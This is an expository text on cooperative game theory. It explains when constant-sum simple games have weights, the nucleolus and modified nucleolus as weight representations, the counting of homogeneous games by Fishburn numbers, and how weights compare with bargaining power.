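A constant-sum game is weighted exactly when some division of the unit gives every winning coalition more than half, so we can use the least core to check whether weights exist.

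Suppose first that the game has weights, scaled to add up to 1. The complement of a winning coalition loses, so it weighs less than the winning coalition. Each winning coalition therefore weighs more than 1/2, so the scaled weights are a division of the required kind.

Now suppose that some division gives every winning coalition more than 1/2. The complement of a losing coalition wins, so it receives more than 1/2 and the losing coalition receives less than 1/2. The shares therefore serve as weights, and the quota can be the smallest total share of any winning coalition.

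The nucleolus of a weighted constant-sum game is itself a set of weights for that game. Some division of the prize gives every winning coalition more than half, and the nucleolus makes the smallest share received by any winning coalition as large as possible. So the nucleolus also gives every winning coalition more than half. Montero credits this result to Bezalel Peleg's *On weights of constant-sum majority games* (1968).

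Peleg's result answered a question from Isbell, who had found a twelve-player game with two minimal sets of whole-number weights. Isbell wanted a rule that would assign every game unique weights, even if those weights were not whole numbers. The nucleolus does this for constant-sum games. According to *On minimum integer representations of weighted games* (2011), Peleg also proved that when all the minimal winning coalitions can have equal weight, the nucleolus is proportional to the smallest whole-number weights.

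The Fano plane game fails the test. Each player is on three of the seven winning lines, so the lines' shares add up to 3, and at least one line receives no more than 3/7. An equal division gives every line exactly 3/7, so 3/7 is the best possible guarantee. Since this is less than 1/2, the game has no weights.

The six-player committee with a fixed list of three-to-three results only just fails. It has six winning coalitions that together include each player three times, so these coalitions also receive 3 units in total, or 1/2 on average. Equal shares give each coalition exactly 1/2, and no division can give all six more than that.

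The test also measures how far a constant-sum game is from being weighted. If m is the most that we can guarantee to every winning coalition, *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting* gives the game's excess as 1 − 2m. This is the weight of the heaviest losing coalition, 1 − m, minus the weight of the lightest winning coalition, m, since the two coalitions are complements.

### Weighted games that are not constant-sum

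Neither direction of the test holds for simple games in general. The two-station network with an extra link in front cannot be represented by weights, but if the extra link receives the whole unit, every winning coalition gets more than half. In the weighted game [1; 1, 1], each player wins alone, but the two players cannot both receive more than half.

The nucleolus can also fail to represent a weighted game. In an example from Montero, the game [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] has minimal winning coalitions {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3,4}. Players 1, 2 and 3 each appear in two of these and player 4 in one, so the three coalitions' payoffs sum to 2 − x4, where x4 is player 4's share of a prize of 1. The worst-paid coalition therefore receives at most 2/3, and only the division (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) achieves this, so it is the nucleolus. It gives player 4 nothing, although player 4 is not a null player. Used as weights,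 these shares give the losing coalition {2,3} the same total as the winning coalition {1,2}.

Sudhölter (1996), in *The Modified Nucleolus as Canonical Representation of Weighted Majority Games*, solves this problem by comparing coalitions with each other. The modified nucleolus first minimizes the difference between the largest and smallest shortfalls, then the next largest difference between two coalitions, and so on. The largest shortfall is 1 minus the share of the worst-paid winning coalition, and the smallest is minus the share of the best-paid losing coalition. Their difference is therefore

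1 + (best-paid losing coalition's share − worst-paid winning coalition's share).

Minimizing it separates winning from losing coalitions as widely as possible, so the result is a set of weights whenever the game has any.

Sudhölter's example is a market with one seller and two buyers, where a sale needs the seller and at least one buyer. This is the game [3; 2, 1, 1]. The nucleolus gives everything to the seller, who has a veto. The modified nucleolus gives the seller 1/2 and each buyer 1/4, because the two buyers together can also block any sale.

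### Homogeneous games

A weighted game is homogeneous if it has a representation in which every minimal winning coalition weighs exactly the quota. The constant-sum game [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] is homogeneous, since player 1 and any one other player together weigh 3, and so do the other three players together. The representation [4; 3, 2, 1, 1] describes the same game but does not show that it is homogeneous, because players 1 and 2 together weigh 5, which is more than the quota.

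The game [5; 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1] is also constant-sum, but it has no homogeneous weights. Its minimal winning coalitions are two large players with one small player, one large player with all three small players, and the three large players together. Coalitions of the first two kinds weigh 5, but the third weighs 6.

Other weights cannot remove the difference. Suppose all the minimal winning coalitions had the same weight. Comparing {1,2,3} with {1,2,4}, {1,2,5} and {1,2,6} shows that player 3 would weigh the same as each small player. Comparing {1,2,3} with {1,3,4} and {2,3,4} shows the same for players 2 and 1. All six players would then have equal weight, so the three members of {1,2,3} could weigh as much as the four members of {1,4,5,6} only if every weight were zero, which is impossible with a positive quota.

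Every weighted game with up to three players is homogeneous. With four players, the only exceptions are [3; 2, 2, 1, 1] and [4; 3, 2, 2, 1]. The dual of the second, [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], is homogeneous, so duality does not preserve homogeneity.

Isbell studied homogeneous constant-sum games in 1959 and called their weights "efficient". Of the 114 weighted constant-sum games with seven players and no null players, Isbell found that 23 are homogeneous. Their homogeneous weights are unique and are the smallest possible whole numbers. In increasing order, the weights grow no faster than the Fibonacci numbers.

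### Counting homogeneous games

In November 2026, Joris (2026), in *Fishburn Numbers Count Homogeneous Games*, determined the number of homogeneous games for any number of players. Games that differ only in the players' names count as one. If we leave out games with null players, the number of homogeneous games with n players is the nth Fishburn number, which is the coefficient of qⁿ in

[1 − (1 − q)] + [1 − (1 − q)][1 − (1 − q)²] + [1 − (1 − q)][1 − (1 − q)²][1 − (1 − q)³] + ...

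The Fishburn numbers also count the possible orders of n unnamed events, where one event comes before another if it ends before the other begins. Two events either overlap or one follows the other, so the second Fishburn number is 2. The corresponding two-player games are "both must agree" and "either is enough".

To include games with null players, we add up the first n Fishburn numbers, because removing the null players from a homogeneous game leaves a smaller homogeneous game with no null players.

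| Players | Homogeneous, no null players | All homogeneous games | Share of weighted games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 15 | 23 | 92% |
| 5 | 53 | 76 | 65% |
| 6 | 217 | 293 | 26% |
| 7 | 1,014 | 1,307 | 4.4% |
| 8 | 5,335 | 6,642 | 1 in 411 |
| 9 | 31,240 | 37,882 | 1 in 26,215 |

In 2021, Peter Bala noticed the pattern for up to nine players and asked whether it continued. Joris started from a recursive formula that Sudhölter had found in 1989, turned it into an equation for a power series, and showed that the solution is the series above. The proof shows that the totals are equal, but it doesn't pair each game with a particular order of events.

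For large n, going from n players to n + 1 multiplies the number of homogeneous games by about 6n/π², or 0.61n. The logarithm of that number therefore grows like n log n. The logarithm of the number of weighted games grows like n², so the share of weighted games that are homogeneous approaches zero.

### Weights as prices

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used homogeneous weights to predict how a winning coalition would divide the prize. Each player's price is their weight divided by the quota. A minimal winning coalition forms, pays each member their price, and leaves nothing for anyone else. In [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], player 1's price is 2/3 and everyone else's is 1/3. This allows four divisions:

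- (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0)
- (2/3, 0, 1/3, 0)
- (2/3, 0, 0, 1/3)
- (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

One division beats another if every member of some winning coalition prefers it. Sudhölter, in *Star-shapedness of the kernel for homogeneous games*, notes that in a homogeneous constant-sum game, the divisions at these prices form what von Neumann and Morgenstern called a stable set. This means that none of them beats another, and every division outside the set loses to one inside it.

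To prove the first property, suppose that a division in the set pays the minimal winning coalition T and beats another division in the set. The players who prefer the first division receive something from it, so they belong to T. They form a winning coalition, so they are all of T, because T is minimal. In the other division, each of them receives less than their price. They therefore receive nothing, since a division in the set pays each player either their price or nothing. The other division then pays a winning coalition disjoint from T, which is impossible in a proper game.

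For the second property, take any division and the players who receive less than their prices in it. If these players win together, they contain a minimal winning coalition, and the division that gives its members their full prices beats the original. If they lose, the other players win because the game is strong, so the others contain a minimal winning coalition whose members all receive at least their prices. Their prices add up to the whole unit, so they receive exactly their prices and nobody else receives anything. The original division was therefore already in the set.

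These prices would not work in [5; 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1]. Each large player would get 2/5 and each small one 1/5, so a coalition of the three large players would need 6/5 of a unit to pay its members.

Montero shows that the nucleolus can provide prices here too: 2/9 for each large player and 1/9 for each small one. Suppose the player who forms a coalition pays the other members their prices and keeps the rest. That player will choose a winning coalition with the lowest total price, which is 5/9. Nine such coalitions have two large players, and three have one. If each of the nine forms with probability 2/27 and each of the three with probability 1/9, every player is in the winning coalition with probability 5/9. No player is in greater demand than another, so there is no pressure on the prices to change.

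The Shapley-Shubik index gives each large player 7/30 and each small player 3/30. If each player demands that share of the prize, the winning coalition with the lowest total demand always has one large player and all three small ones. Every small player is then always included, while each large player is included only a third of the time on average, so the small players could demand more.

### Seats and bargaining shares

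A party's share of the seats can be very different from its bargaining strength, which is an obvious objection to treating weights as prices. If three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats and a majority needs 51, any two of them can form a government. The nucleolus gives each party a third of the prize, even the one with 2 seats.

This does not contradict Peleg's theorem, because equal weights represent the same game as the seat totals. The set of winning coalitions determines the relevant prices.

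Bargaining theory supports the equal division in this case. In a model by David Baron and John Ferejohn, a randomly chosen player proposes a division, and it takes effect if a winning coalition accepts. Otherwise, the process starts again with a new random proposer. Suppose each party's chance of proposing equals its share of the seats. Each party accepts an offer of 1/3, so the proposer keeps 2/3. If the large parties choose the small one as their partner 48 times out of 49, its expected share is

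0.02 × 2/3 + 0.98 × 48/49 × 1/3 = 1/3.

The small party seldom makes a proposal, but it is almost always in the winning coalition.

The right to propose can still change the shares. In [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], the nucleolus gives player 1 a share of 2/5. Montero shows that the Baron-Ferejohn model gives the same expected share whenever player 1 proposes at most half the time. If player 1 proposes 60% of the time, its expected share rises to 1/2.

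Seats become a better guide when every voter is small. Kurz, Napel and Nohn (2013), in *The nucleolus of large majority games*, prove that the gaps between the players' shares of the weight and their nucleolus shares add up to at most

2 × (largest share of the weight)/min(q, 1 − q),

where q is the quota as a fraction of the total weight. If no voter has more than 1% of the weight and the quota is half, the gaps add up to at most 4 percentage points.

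Smaller bodies can be much less predictable. Kurz and colleagues consider five voters of weight 4 and several of weight 1, with a majority threshold of 58%. With six or eight small voters, the nucleolus is exactly proportional to the weights, but with seven it gives the small voters nothing. In later work on legislative bargaining, Montero warns that shares may differ substantially from weights even in homogeneous games. Kurz and colleagues also describe the laboratory evidence as mixed on whether the nucleolus predicts the results of majority bargaining.
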